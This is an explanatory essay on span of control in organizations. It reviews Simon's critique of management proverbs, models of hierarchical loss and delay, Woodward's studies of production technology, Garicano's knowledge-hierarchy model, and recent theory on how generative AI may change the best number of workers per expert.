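Switching between people also takes time, because the supervisor has to recall where things stood. Studies of people operating several robots have measured this kind of delay. The manager in the earlier invented example has 24 hours a week, enough for twelve subordinates at two hours each. If the manager needs an extra five minutes per conversation to recall where things stood, the span depends on how the two hours are divided. With eight conversations of a quarter of an hour, each subordinate takes up two hours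 and forty minutes, and the span falls to nine. With two conversations of an hour, the span is eleven, because the manager switches less often, even though the manager's memory is the same.

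## What each extra layer costs: the case against narrow spans

The arguments from relationships and attention both concern a single supervisor, who is better off with fewer subordinates. But someone else must then direct the rest. In the earlier example of 600 workers, narrowing the span from five to four adds 52 supervisors and a layer of management. In 1946, Herbert Simon argued against narrow spans because of the drawbacks of such extra layers.

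### Two maxims that contradict each other

Simon complained in *The Proverbs of Administration* that the accepted principles of management were like proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. Anyone can justify caution with "look before you leap" and haste with "he who hesitates is lost". A scientific theory has to establish what is false as well as what is true. Simon remarked that Newton would have added little to knowledge by announcing that particles of matter either attract or repel each other.

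The maxim "keep spans small" often conflicts with another, which is to let a matter pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. Analysts already relied on this second maxim to simplify office procedures, and Simon thought the arguments for it were just as good as those for small spans.

He showed this with two proposals for reorganizing a small health department. The first concerns a department where all eleven employees report to the health officer. Some of them lack technical training, so the health officer spends too much time on details such as treatments at the venereal disease clinic. Under the proposal, a new medical officer would run the clinics and child hygiene, one inspector would become chief inspector, and one nurse would become head nurse. The health officer could then plan the whole programme and work with other agencies.

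The second proposal starts from a department that already has this extra layer. It reports that approvals are slow, that too many matters go through repeated reviews, and that the four best-trained of the twelve employees mostly do administration. The medical officer would stay in charge of the clinics, but the chief inspector and head nurse would go back to inspecting and nursing, and the health officer's secretary would take over the work schedules. Nine people would then report to the health officer. According to the proposal, this would add little work because few matters other than schedules and policy require coordination.

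Each proposal is convincing on its own, and neither maxim helps to choose between them. It would help to know how the health officer spends the week. The first proposal assumes that each untrained employee takes a lot of the officer's time, while the second assumes that coordinating them takes very little. Both could be true of the same department. If the health officer has 24 hours a week for supervision, nine employees fit easily at two hours each (18 hours) but not at three (27 hours).

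Simon argued that narrow spans create red tape. When two people in different branches need a decision, the matter has to go up to their nearest common superior and come back down as an order. This route gets longer as layers are added. For example, a firm with 4,096 workers can form a regular pyramid with a span of either four or eight. With a span of four, it has six layers of supervisors, and a matter between two workers picked at random takes about 11 handovers on average. With a span of eight, it has four layers, and the average is about eight.

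These figures are upper limits, because they assume that workers in different departments never settle anything directly, as Suojanen thought senior executives do.

Simon accepted that a supervisor with too many subordinates loses control over them. He wanted to know what number was best, and complained that people who proposed three, five or eleven had never explained how they chose it. This was a little unfair to Graicunas, who had published his reasoning, although he assumed the limit he was trying to prove.

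Simon wanted to keep the principles. He compared them to closet space, which matters in a house, though nobody would design a house to maximize it. A narrow span is likewise one advantage to balance against others, and only research could show how much weight each should get. Such research would need an organization with measurable goals and enough experimental control to isolate the effect of a change in structure. In public administration, he found almost no research of this kind except studies of how many cases a social worker should handle.

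### The defence of Gulick

Simon took most of his quotations from Gulick, who had himself declined to name an ideal number. The political scientist Thomas Hammond defended Gulick in 1990. He argued first that Simon and Gulick did not disagree about the number, since both thought nobody had studied the question properly. Georgiou, who later assessed Hammond's defence, accepts this. Hammond also pointed out that Gulick's essay never recommends keeping the number of levels to a minimum. Georgiou thinks this misses the point because Simon never accused Gulick of recommending it.

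Georgiou has a different defence, which is that Gulick made the right span depend on circumstances and claimed no general optimum, whereas Simon looked for one that would hold in any context. This is fair to Gulick but doubtful about Simon, because it leaves out the last third of Simon's article, which deals with how to weigh all the relevant criteria in a concrete situation. Both men therefore expected the answer to vary from one organization to another.

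Gulick and Simon differed more in which problems they considered. Gulick's conditions determine how hard the supervisor's job is, but they leave out the burden an extra layer puts on everyone else. Gulick saw that a narrow span at the top can conflict with keeping the work within each department similar, because with fewer departments, each may have to take in unlike activities. But that problem comes from having few departments, while Simon's red tape comes from having many levels. Simon's objection therefore stands even if he misjudged Gulick.

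### Losses that compound

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gives a formula for how much of a superior's intention survives as it passes down through layers of subordinates. It assumes that each subordinate carries out only a fraction α of the intention that reaches them, where α is between 0 and 1. After k handovers, the surviving share is α^k.

Suppose that 90% of the intention behind an instruction survives each handover in the firm with 4,096 workers. With a span of eight, instructions from the top pass through four handovers, and 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the intention reaches the workers. With a span of four, there are six handovers, and 0.9^6, or about 53%, reaches them. The firm with the narrower span loses useful effort equal to that of about 510 workers, and it needs 780 more supervisors (1,365 instead of 585).

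This comparison is biased against narrow spans because it uses the same 90% for both. A supervisor with four subordinates has twice as much time for each as one with eight, so less should go wrong at each handover. The two hierarchies do equally well if the narrower one keeps 93.2% per handover, since 0.932^6 is also about 66%. Halving the span from eight to four therefore improves control only if it cuts the loss per handover from 10% to below 6.8%. That is quite possible where subordinates need a lot of explanation, but unlikely where they already know what to do. The break-even point is the same for any size of workforce, because a larger one adds layers to both hierarchies in proportion. Even if control improves, the firm still has to pay the extra supervisors.

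Williamson asked why firms don't grow without limit. With a span of eight and α at 90%, each new layer multiplies the workforce by eight but its useful output by only 7.2. Suppose a worker whose effort was all useful would earn the firm 1.6 times what they cost, including a share of the supervisors' pay. With four layers of supervisors, 66% of the effort is useful, and the worker earns 1.05 times their cost. A fifth layer lowers these figures to 59% and 0.94, so the firm loses money on every worker. A higher α allows more layers and a larger firm.

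To justify the compounding, Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a text or drawing along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions often turned into their opposites. A drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version. Williamson argued that reports going up a hierarchy and instructions going down it get distorted in the same way, even when everyone wants what the superior wants.

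But messages probably degrade less in a firm than in Bartlett's chains, because an employee can ask what an instruction meant, reread it or check with a colleague, and a chief executive can visit the shop floor. The experiments also don't provide a value of α for a firm, so the 90% in the example is as arbitrary as Graicunas's ceiling of 12 cross relationships. In the model every layer causes loss, whereas in Luis Garicano's later model higher layers solve problems that lower ones can't.

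The economists Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that the effect of extra layers on a firm's size depends on how supervisors monitor their staff. If employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them, the number of layers does not limit the firm's size. This argument deals well with shirking, since people who might be watched at any moment have a reason to keep working, but less well with misunderstanding, which surprise inspections don't prevent.

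Losses may also get worse over time, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). In its simulation, a superior with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and so gets worse information the next time. Over 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly in eight runs out of ten. This happened only after the researchers changed the equations so that bad questions did disproportionate harm. In their earlier version, where answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, control never collapsed. The simulation shows what could happen under the changed assumption. The researchers take it as support for the view that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, though they concede that it proves nothing.

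### Wages against delay

Williamson counted lost effort and wages against each extra layer. In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), which supported Hamilton's by-law, Keren and Levhari instead weighed wages against slow decisions.

An invented example shows why the model's spans widen toward the bottom, and why they even out when wages are ignored. An organization has 512 workers below three layers of supervisors, so the spans of the three layers must multiply to 512. Each supervisor explains a new decision to one direct report at a time, taking an hour with each. A supervisor with eight reports therefore reaches the last one after eight hours, and the longest wait in the organization, in hours, is the sum of the three spans.

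| Spans from top to bottom | Supervisors | Hours until the last worker hears |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 16 | 1 + 4 + 32 = 37 | 28 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 | 24 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 1 + 16 + 128 = 145 | 28 |

A wide span at the top is expensive because it increases the number of supervisors in every layer below. Only workers come below the bottom layer of supervisors, and their number is fixed, so a wide span there adds no supervisors. The organization therefore saves wages by putting its narrowest spans at the top.

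The delay depends only on the sum of the spans, not their order. For a given product of the spans, the sum is smallest when they are equal, so an organization that cares only about speed should make them equal. Switching from the first structure to the second saves four hours but takes 36 more supervisors, which pays only if each hour saved is worth more than the wages of nine supervisors. It might well be worth that much to an army, but probably not to an insurance office. Keren and Levhari cite evidence that spans do widen toward the bottom in businesses and tend to be more uniform in armies.

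Their result does not depend on how they set up the problem. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, points out that much of the earlier work allowed fractional numbers of layers, an approximation that can give the wrong number of layers. His model avoids this approximation and still produces the same pattern under fairly general conditions. In that model, subordinates duplicate each other's work unless their superior spends time coordinating them. An hour of coordination near the top prevents duplication throughout a large part of the organization, so senior managers should spend more time on it. Because that time is expensive, the organization should also have few senior managers.

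We can't conclude from any of this whether an organization in a hurry should have wide or narrow spans. Both of Simon's maxims are supposed to make an organization faster. Hamilton's politician with seventeen subchiefs caused delay because everyone had to wait for him, while Simon's health department was slow because matters had to pass through an extra level. In the example, nine layers with a span of two would inform the last worker after only 18 hours, but would need 511 supervisors. Now suppose each layer also holds a decision for two hours before passing it on. The nine layers then take 36 hours, while three layers with a span of eight take 30.

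So the answer depends on whether matters spend more time waiting for a busy supervisor or moving between levels. Patacconi's later article, *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (2009), also considers the benefits of specialization. When these are substantial, greater urgency tends to widen spans and flatten the hierarchy. According to the 2005 version, this is more likely when handing work down involves a large fixed delay and coordination is easy.

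### Flatter firms and where decisions go

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) examined managers' job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large American companies and found that the companies had become flatter. The number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. More division heads reported directly to the chief executive, and more became company officers.

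By Williamson's formula, if 90% of a chief executive's intention survives each handover, 81% reaches a division head when one manager sits between them. If the firm removes that manager, more gets through as long as the single remaining handover preserves more than 81%. The chief executive can therefore give each subordinate a good deal less attention than before, and the firm saves the manager's salary.

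Competition seems to be one reason firms flattened. Guadalupe and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* followed large American firms from 1986 to 1999 and used trade liberalization as a natural experiment, since it exposed firms to competition they hadn't chosen. When competition increased, firms removed positions between the chief executive and division managers and gave the chief executive more direct reports. They could have done this to decide faster or, more simply, to save money by cutting managers, although division managers' total pay went up.

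A flatter hierarchy may not leave more decisions to subordinates, although Patacconi connects delayering with decentralization. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, found that functional managers accounted for most of the doubling in chief executives' direct reports since the mid-1980s. A functional manager is responsible for one activity, such as marketing or research, across the company, while a general manager runs a whole business within it.

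This kind of flattening can centralize decisions. If a company puts its head of marketing at the same level as the division heads, that person can start making decisions that each division used to make for itself. Removing the manager above the division heads also lets the chief executive intervene directly in their work. But a chief executive with twice as many direct reports has less time to intervene with each.

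Reporting lines alone cannot show which effect is stronger. These studies also concern the top of the hierarchy, so they provide little evidence about spans further down. In 1946, Simon asked for descriptions of organizations that list which decisions each person makes and what influences those decisions. A researcher would need such descriptions from before and after a layer was removed to find out who took over its decisions.

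## Routine work and production technology: Woodward's studies and later tests

In the 1950s, the industrial sociologist Joan Woodward surveyed manufacturers in South Essex, east of London, and measured spans at the bottom of the hierarchy as well as the top. She found that the span of first-line supervisors, who directly manage the workers, varied greatly with how the firm made its goods.

Woodward worked at a local technical college. Its Human Relations Research Unit opened in 1953, partly with Marshall Plan money, according to the *Introduction* (2010) to a book of essays in her honour. She published her first results in a pamphlet in 1958 and a full account in 1965.

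### The survey

Mintzberg (1979), in *The Structuring of Organizations*, describes the survey in detail. Woodward's team studied about half of the manufacturers in the area and spent half a day to a week at each. They recorded each firm's spans at several levels, how far it relied on formal rules, the share of administrators in its staff, and its history and commercial success. Woodward's chart of first-line spans covers 78 firms. Meier and Bohte put the sample at more than 200, but that is probably the number of all manufacturers in the area.

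She sorted the firms' production systems into three broad classes:

- Unit and small-batch production: single items or small lots made to a customer's order, prototypes, and large equipment built in stages.
- Large-batch and mass production: long runs of a standard product, often on an assembly line.
- Process production: chemicals made in a multipurpose plant, or liquids, gases and crystalline substances made in a continuous flow.

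| | Unit and small batch | Large batch and mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the chart | 23 | 30 | 25 |
| First-line supervisor's span (average) | about 23 | about 48 | about 13 |
| Middle managers' spans | widest | intermediate | narrowest |
| Chief executive's span (average) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Layers of management in production | fewest | more | most |
| Non-managers per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |

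First-line spans were widest in mass production, while chief executives' spans rose from unit to mass to process production. A typical process firm therefore had a wide span at the top and narrow ones below. Even the lowest first-line average, 13, was more than twice Urwick's upper limit of six. In mass production, some first-line supervisors had about 90 workers. Hardly any unit or process firm reached the mass-production average, so a few extreme firms can't explain the difference.

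Woodward treated the three classes as a scale of rising technical complexity. R. G. Hunt objected that unit production can be as complex as process production, which is plausible for a firm that builds prototypes. William Starbuck thought the scale mainly measured how smoothly production runs, from irregular orders through a steady output of separate items to an unbroken flow. Mintzberg prefers Starbuck's reading. On either reading, first-line spans rise and then fall along the scale, so more complex or smoother production does not always widen the span.

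### How one supervisor can direct 48 workers

A supervisor who spent a whole 40-hour week supervising could give each of 23 workers an hour and 44 minutes, but each of 48 workers only 50 minutes. Mass production must therefore reduce the supervision each worker needs. Mintzberg attributes the difference to standardization, which means fixing in advance how work is done or what its output must satisfy. He argues that standards and informal agreement among workers can each replace some of a supervisor's instructions.

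Mass production differs from custom work in several ways, including repetition, and each affects a different part of the supervisor's load. Someone who does the same operation every day soon learns it and needs few new instructions, whereas each custom order may need a new explanation. First-line supervisors in Woodward's unit firms worked closely with their operators and relied on long practical experience. Supervisors and managers there were on average about ten years older than those elsewhere.

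Standard procedures have an effect separate from that of repetition, because a job can repeat every day and still leave the worker to decide how to do it. In mass production, planners make most of these decisions before the work starts, so fewer exceptions (cases a subordinate cannot settle) reach the supervisor. R. G. Hunt thought that the remaining exceptions in such firms were also less critical, and that formal routines could deal with many of them.

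Machines can also coordinate work by setting its pace. Workers on an assembly line depend on one another, but a moving line delivers the work at a fixed speed, so the supervisor hardly needs to arrange the handovers between them until something stops. A row of 48 workers has 47 handovers, and spending a quarter of an hour a week on each would take the supervisor nearly 12 hours.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a simpler example of a machine replacing supervision. Before typewriters, offices commonly had rules about the size and clarity of handwriting. Typewriters made the rules, and the work of enforcing them, unnecessary.

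An invented example shows how these effects could double a span. The supervisor has 2,400 minutes a week, all of them for supervision.

| Weekly minutes per worker | Custom work | Mass production | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | 25 | 5 | repetition |
| Answering questions | 30 | 15 | standard procedures |
| Checking | 20 | 20 | none |
| Coordinating | 15 | 5 | machine pacing |
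| Coaching | 10 | 5 | repetition |
| Total | 100 | 50 | |
| Feasible span | 24 | 48 | |

Checking now takes up 40% of the supervisor's time instead of 20%, although it takes no longer per worker. To widen the span again, the firm will have to make checking quicker too. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) describes one way to do this. Where groups of workers repeat the same operation, management controls the work through each person's output figures. The paper says this is why the rule of narrow spans doesn't apply at the lowest level, where Graicunas himself had made an exception for routine work. It adds that senior workers in many industrial operations lead unofficially. An organization chart would then show a supervisor with a very wide span and leave out the workers who share the supervision.

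### Where the rest of the work goes

Standardization shifts some of the supervisor's work to other people, who have to design the procedures, keep them up to date and schedule the runs. Woodward's ratios give a rough idea of how much management this requires. Suppose a mass-production firm has 480 operators and no other non-managers. At a span of 48, it needs ten first-line supervisors. At one manager for every 16 other employees, it has 30 managers in total, so about 20 of them must be doing something other than directing operators.

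The same calculation for unit production gives about 21 first-line supervisors and 21 managers in total. This can't be exactly right, because it leaves no managers above the supervisors, and the averages may not combine neatly. Still, the contrast with mass producers is large. They had twice the first-line span of unit producers but more managers for the same number of employees. A firm that counts only the supervisors it saves by standardizing will overestimate the savings.

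When work is standardized, a wide span need not give subordinates more independence. Mintzberg argues that the most tightly controlled people in an organization are typically in its largest units, doing unskilled work under detailed rules. Their supervisor may seldom speak to them, but the rules leave them little to decide.

Mintzberg's example of an extreme span is Bank of America around 1960, when more than 600 Californian branches reported directly to headquarters. The bank's officers said they wanted no layer in between that would take authority away from the branch managers. Mintzberg doubted that this fully explained the span. He thought it would also require tight control of each branch's results, many rules and much training. He had also spoken to 80 branch managers from large Canadian banks, whose main complaint was that head-office rules kept them from acting as real managers.

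The branches also served separate customers, so headquarters had little to coordinate. The bank's span therefore can't show how much standardization helps when tasks depend on each other. Woodward's assembly lines are better evidence for that.

### Why process plants have small crews

First-line supervisors in Woodward's process firms had only about 13 workers each. If standardization widens spans, theirs should have been the widest, because a process plant such as an oil refinery does the same thing day and night, under closer control than any assembly line.

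This is because the standards are built into the machinery. Mass production turns much of the work into simple routines that people still carry out, while in an automated plant the machines do them. Mintzberg mentions a giant refinery run by six people who only monitor it. Most other workers in such plants do skilled maintenance, and R. G. Hunt described process firms as concerned only with exceptions. Because automation removes the easiest jobs first, the average remaining job can become harder to supervise.

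This is probably one reason for the narrow span. Another is that skilled people who coordinate their own work need to talk to each other, which is easier in a small group. Mintzberg cites one study in which groups of more than ten tended to split into cliques, and another in which groups of five to seven were best at reaching consensus. He also points out that organizations appoint a head for every unit, however small, even if that person does little more than speak for it. A head with a narrow span may therefore have little supervising to do.

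Self-coordination could therefore widen spans, because it reduces the supervisor's load, or narrow them, because it works best in small groups. A firm could keep its crews small and still have a wide span by putting one supervisor over several crews. If each crew had its own supervisor instead, a survey would record narrow spans even if those supervisors had time to spare.

The number of workers available also limits the span. If a plant needs only six operators on a shift, their supervisor cannot have 48. A narrow span in a process plant is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor has a heavy load. Researchers would have to observe how the supervisor spends the day to find out whether he or she could direct more people.

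The automation explanation also doesn't fit every process-production firm. Steelmaking counts as process production, but Mintzberg notes that it can require a large operating workforce. People still do much of the routine work in those plants, so the case for small crews is weaker.

Woodward found that the small crews in process firms also had closer and more informal relationships with their supervisors than crews in mass production did, and she thought this probably helped industrial relations. Of the three classes, her mass-production firms had the most hostility and suspicion. She thought the conflict between the technical demands of production and the social life of the workforce could not be resolved, even in a well-run firm. Some of this tension may come from dull work rather than wide spans, and her survey cannot separate the two.

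### Chief executives

Chief executives supervise managers, so standard procedures on the shop floor cannot directly explain why these executives' spans rise from four to seven to ten. Mintzberg suggests that the heads of unit-production firms had less time to supervise because irregular orders forced them to spend more time with customers.

Process firms had better-qualified managers, including more graduates, and gave them more training. Like Hamilton's experienced branch heads, these managers may have referred fewer matters upward, which would fit the wide spans of their chief executives. This is a guess, because the averages for each class do not show how often managers asked for decisions.

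### Did the successful firms have typical spans?

Woodward also found that the commercially successful firms in each class had spans close to the typical figure for that class. Meier and Bohte turned this into a testable hypothesis that an organization performs best if its span is near the average for organizations of its type. On this view, a first-line span of 48 may be right for a car factory but far too wide for a shipyard.

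The idea is attractive because it replaces a universal limit with one that depends on the work, but her evidence for it is thin. Each class had only 23 to 30 firms. If one in five counted as successful, there would be about five or six per class, and changing the rating of a single firm could noticeably move their average. The team also had only general information about success, from visits that sometimes lasted half a day. A firm can do well because of a good product, a growing market or weak competitors, whatever its spans are.

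Some of her own figures also fit the pattern badly. In five successful firms, the chief executive had more than twelve direct reports, which is above the average for every class. These exceptions make it hard to use the average as a target, though they do not refute the general tendency.

Even a strong tendency for successful firms to have typical spans would not show that those spans cause success. A firm in trouble may move away from the usual span, for instance by laying off workers faster than supervisors. Successful firms may also imitate each other. Meier and Bohte criticized the mix of industries in Woodward's sample and tested the claim on Texas school districts, which all do the same kind of work. They did not find the relationship she proposed.

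### Technology, size or the task itself

Later researchers asked whether technology caused Woodward's pattern. The best-known challenge came from the Aston group, based at what became Aston University in Birmingham. They studied 46 organizations in the area and found that larger ones generally had more specialized jobs and more standardized procedures. A firm might therefore have written rules because of its size rather than its technology.

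The group also measured technology with a scale that, unlike Woodward's classes, could compare factories with services. It was one of several scales and rated how automated, rigid and closely connected an organization's flow of work was. A car factory, a food manufacturer and a swimming-baths department scored high, while shops and a building firm scored low.

In *Operations Technology and Organization Structure*, Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969) used the group's data to test whether technology is strongly related to an organization's overall structure. They tested a varied sample from the English Midlands and then the manufacturers alone, checking for both straight and curved relationships. The general claim mostly failed, because technology was related to only a few measures, all concerning the proportions of employees in particular kinds of jobs.

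Their explanation was that technology affects only the parts of an organization next to the flow of work. In a small firm, that is nearly every part, because even the head is close to the shop floor. In a large one, technology may affect how many people work in maintenance or inspection but have little effect on the wider hierarchy.

First-line supervisors work right beside the machines, so technology should affect their spans, as Woodward found. Chief executives of large firms do not work beside the machines, so the rise she found in their spans, from four to ten, needs another explanation or may not hold elsewhere. Van Niekerk (1979), in *Organization Theory*, concluded that the Aston studies and their replications had refuted the "technological imperative", the idea that technology dictates structure. That conclusion is fair for the structure of whole organizations but too broad for first-line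 spans.

Bell (1967), in *Determinants of Span of Control*, studied tasks rather than production systems, interviewing supervisors and their employees in a community hospital. Supervisors had narrower spans when their subordinates' jobs were more complex, and when their own jobs were more complex. Both results fit the time budget. But supervisors with complex jobs usually had subordinates with complex jobs too, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of complexity contributed.

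Bell also found no relationship between the span and how closely administrators supervised, which casts doubt on the common assumption that a manager with few subordinates must be watching them closely. The manager may be busy with other things. One hospital can't settle the matter, but unlike the differences in Woodward's survey, these arose inside a single organization, so they can't be due to differences between industries.

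Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, examined production operations in 95 New Jersey manufacturing firms. Other studies had repeatedly found that first-line spans rose and then fell across Woodward's production classes, and Collins and Hull set out to explain why. They concluded that the pattern came from differences in size and task complexity. Technology itself explained little of the variation in first-line spans, whether they measured it by Woodward's classes or by how automated the machinery was.

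Size may matter simply because a small operation doesn't have 48 workers to put under one supervisor. Task complexity is harder to separate from technology, because machinery partly determines which tasks are left for people. If a new machine makes the work more complex and the more complex work narrows the span, an analysis that compares only jobs of equal complexity will find little effect of the machine, even though the machine started the change. The New Jersey result suggests that task complexity predicts span better than the type of machinery does, but it doesn't show that technology is unimportant. Two plants could have identical machines, with operators in the first only loading them and operators in the second also setting them up and repairing them. Bell's findings suggest that supervisors in the second plant would have fewer people each.

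## Competent subordinates and how often they need help

Operators who set up and repair their own machines have more complex jobs, but those who know their machines well may rarely need their supervisor. The economist Luis Garicano built a model on this idea in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). In the model, workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. The feasible span then depends on how often workers need help and how long the help takes.

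### Counting requests for help

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day. Write q for the share of problems that workers pass up, and h for the fraction of the supervisor's day that each of these takes. On average, a worker takes up h × q of the day, so the span that fills the whole day is

s = 1 ÷ (h × q).

| Share passed up (q) | Supervisor's time per problem (h) | Load per worker (h × q) | Span |
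|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 |

Small differences in competence have a large effect on the span. If better training cuts the share of problems that workers pass up from a quarter to a tenth, they solve only a fifth more problems themselves, but their supervisor's span widens from 20 to 50. If they passed up only 5%, the span would double again, to 100.

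In the last row, the remaining problems are harder and the span falls back to 20. Some increase in difficulty is likely, because training usually removes the easy questions first. But this can't cancel the whole gain unless the easy questions took no time. With a quarter of problems passed up, the supervisor spends 25 × 0.2 = 5 days on every hundred problems. If the ten hardest took half a day each, they would use all five days and leave nothing for the other fifteen. If the fifteen took a tenth of a day each, the ten hardest would take 0.35 each, and removing the fifteen would widen the span from 20 to 28. The span can narrow only if the supervisor gets new work, for instance because the firm gives its better workers more difficult jobs.

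The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes the supervisor spends the whole day answering questions, so they pile up whenever several arrive together. It also assumes that workers recognize what they can't solve. A problem that someone confidently gets wrong counts as solved, and the supervisor spends no time checking work that nobody has flagged.

### Teaching workers or answering their questions

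Firms can choose how much their workers know, but training costs money. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, set out a simple version of the model in which the firm weighs this cost against the supervisor's time. Their condition amounts to teaching workers one more kind of problem as long as

k < h × p × w,

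where k is the daily cost per worker of having that knowledge, p is the share of all problems that are of this kind, and w is the daily cost of a supervisor.

For example, suppose a supervisor costs $400 a day and h is 0.2. A kind of problem that makes up 1% of the total costs 80 cents per worker per day in supervision, or $176 over 220 working days. A $500 course on how to solve it pays for itself only if the worker stays for nearly three years. This is another reason a stable organization can have wider spans, as Gulick thought. Very rare problems aren't worth teaching everyone to solve, so they go to the supervisor, which is called management by exception.

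Technology can change this balance in two ways. If it makes knowledge easier to acquire, workers learn more and ask less, so the span widens. If it makes communication easier, the span can widen or narrow. Suppose better messaging cuts h from 0.2 to 0.16. If workers still pass up a quarter of their problems, the span widens from 20 to 25. But quicker answers also give workers less reason to learn, and if they come to pass up 40% of their problems, the span narrows to 15. The span stays at 20 if they pass up about 31%.

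Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with two jobs. Information technology lets nurses diagnose many complaints that once required a highly skilled doctor. Ambassadors, by contrast, now rarely make major decisions, whereas a century ago they could decide matters of war and peace because consulting their government was so difficult.

### Evidence from factories

To test the model, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers in manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. Their sample covers about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how many people each manager directly managed, and were trained to exclude anyone further down. The managers did not know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers had no information about the firms' performance. The researchers matched the answers to a commercial database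 of the technology each firm used between 2000 and 2006.

They treated software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) as a technology that helps production workers solve problems themselves. They treated intranets as a technology that makes communication easier, and measured them by the presence of dedicated data lines between sites.

Plant managers in firms with CAD/CAM had spans about 28% wider than those in other firms, after allowing for size, industry, country and the workforce's education. A typical manager in the sample had six or seven direct reports, so 28% is about two more. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 61%, so the difference could be trivial or very large. Managers in firms with intranets had spans about 2% narrower, with an interval from 12% narrower to 10% wider. That result is not evidence for or against the model, which allows communication technology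 to either widen or narrow the span.

There are several reasons for caution about the CAD/CAM figure. Only about 3% of the firms used the software, so the estimate probably rests on a few dozen of them. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the quality of management, but some other difference between firms could still explain it. The people reporting to the plant manager were also probably not the ones using the software. The median plant had 153 employees, so most of the manager's six or seven direct reports must have led departments. Fewer questions from the shop floor would save these department heads' time before the plant manager's.

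The findings on who makes decisions fit the proposed mechanism more directly. With CAD/CAM, workers were about ten percentage points more likely to control both the pace of work and the allocation of tasks. Workers controlled both in under 8% of firms overall. If the software had only taken over the workers' routine tasks, they should have had less to decide.

The same contrast appeared one level up, where plant managers made more decisions themselves if the firm had software that combined its data in one system, and fewer if it had an intranet. The researchers had some evidence that these two technologies caused the differences. They used two influences on adoption that should not otherwise affect how a firm delegates: the firm's distance from the German town where the leading maker of such software began, and national differences in the price of data lines. They had no comparable method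 for CAD/CAM, so the result for spans remains a correlation.

### Experts with narrow spans

In the same data, doubling the share of graduates in the workforce was associated with a span only about 3% wider. If graduates need less help, their firms must be using most of the time saved for something other than widening spans.

In 1968, the sociologist Peter Blau reported that, among the government agencies he studied, those with highly qualified staff tended to have more managers for each operating employee, which implies narrower spans. This was surprising because one would expect such staff to need fewer managers. His explanation was that a narrow span makes it easier for information to travel upward. Experts know things that their superiors don't, and a superior with few subordinates has time to listen to them.

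In Garicano's model, subordinates ask questions and the superior answers them, so contact only takes up the superior's time. Blau's explanation adds contact that the superior wants. Suppose an expert handles one problem a day and refers one in ten to the superior. If each referred problem takes a fifth of the superior's day, the expert uses 2% of the superior's time on average. If the superior also spends 5% of the day hearing the expert's advice, the total rises to 7% and the span falls from 50 to 14. The expert is as competent as before, and the superior may make better decisions with the advice.

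*Flow of Communications, Expert Qualifications and Organizational Authority Structures* (1971) compared this explanation with observations of how superiors and subordinates dealt with each other. Two case studies broadly fitted it. The third did not, apparently because the need and opportunity for communication also depend on how the organization divides work between its levels. Three cases are too few to show how common the pattern is, but they add direct observation to comparative research that had only inferred communication from formal structure.

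The structural data have other explanations too. Agencies may hire experts for more difficult work, which raises h. They may also reward experienced experts with the title of manager, which adds managers but no supervision. Blau's finding therefore doesn't show that expertise itself increases the need for supervision, though it does show that a firm can't predict the span from its staff's qualifications without knowing what work they do and what their superiors want from them.

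### When AI does the workers' tasks

Recent models extend this approach to AI. The results below are theoretical: they derive what firms should do under stated assumptions and don't measure spans in actual firms.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that as generative AI improves, the optimal span of control first narrows and then widens. They define the span as the number of workers per expert, where the experts handle whatever the workers pass up.

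A made-up example shows how this happens when AI automates the workers' tasks. An office receives 20 problems a day. At first, 20 workers take one each and pass the five hard ones up to an expert. Each of those takes a fifth of the expert's day, so the office needs one expert. AI then takes over much of the routine work, and 12 workers can check its output and do the rest, but the five hard problems still reach the expert. Later, better AI makes it worthwhile for the office to employ more knowledgeable workers, who pass up only two problems.

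| Stage | Workers | Problems passed up daily | Experts needed | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| AI does much of the routine work | 12 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Workers are more knowledgeable | 12 | 2 | 0.4 | 30 |

At the second stage, the expert has fewer subordinates but is just as busy. A firm that mistook the narrower span for spare capacity and cut its experts would create a bottleneck, so Xu and colleagues warn against flattening a hierarchy early.

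Their model assumes that AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, and that only people who know the subject can spot them. Checking and correcting the output takes up workers' or experts' time. An AI that can do more kinds of task does not necessarily make mistakes less often. Automation therefore makes knowledgeable workers more valuable, even though the AI can do many of their tasks, because they catch more errors and send fewer problems up to experts.

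The span also narrows at first in the three other arrangements they study, but for a different reason. AI can assist workers, answer their questions in place of an expert, or help experts answer faster. In each case, the firm can employ less knowledgeable workers, who initially pass more problems up to experts. Better AI widens the span only later, when it saves enough of the experts' time. Helping experts answer faster is much like making communication easier in the factory model, where less training can also cancel out the time saved on each question.

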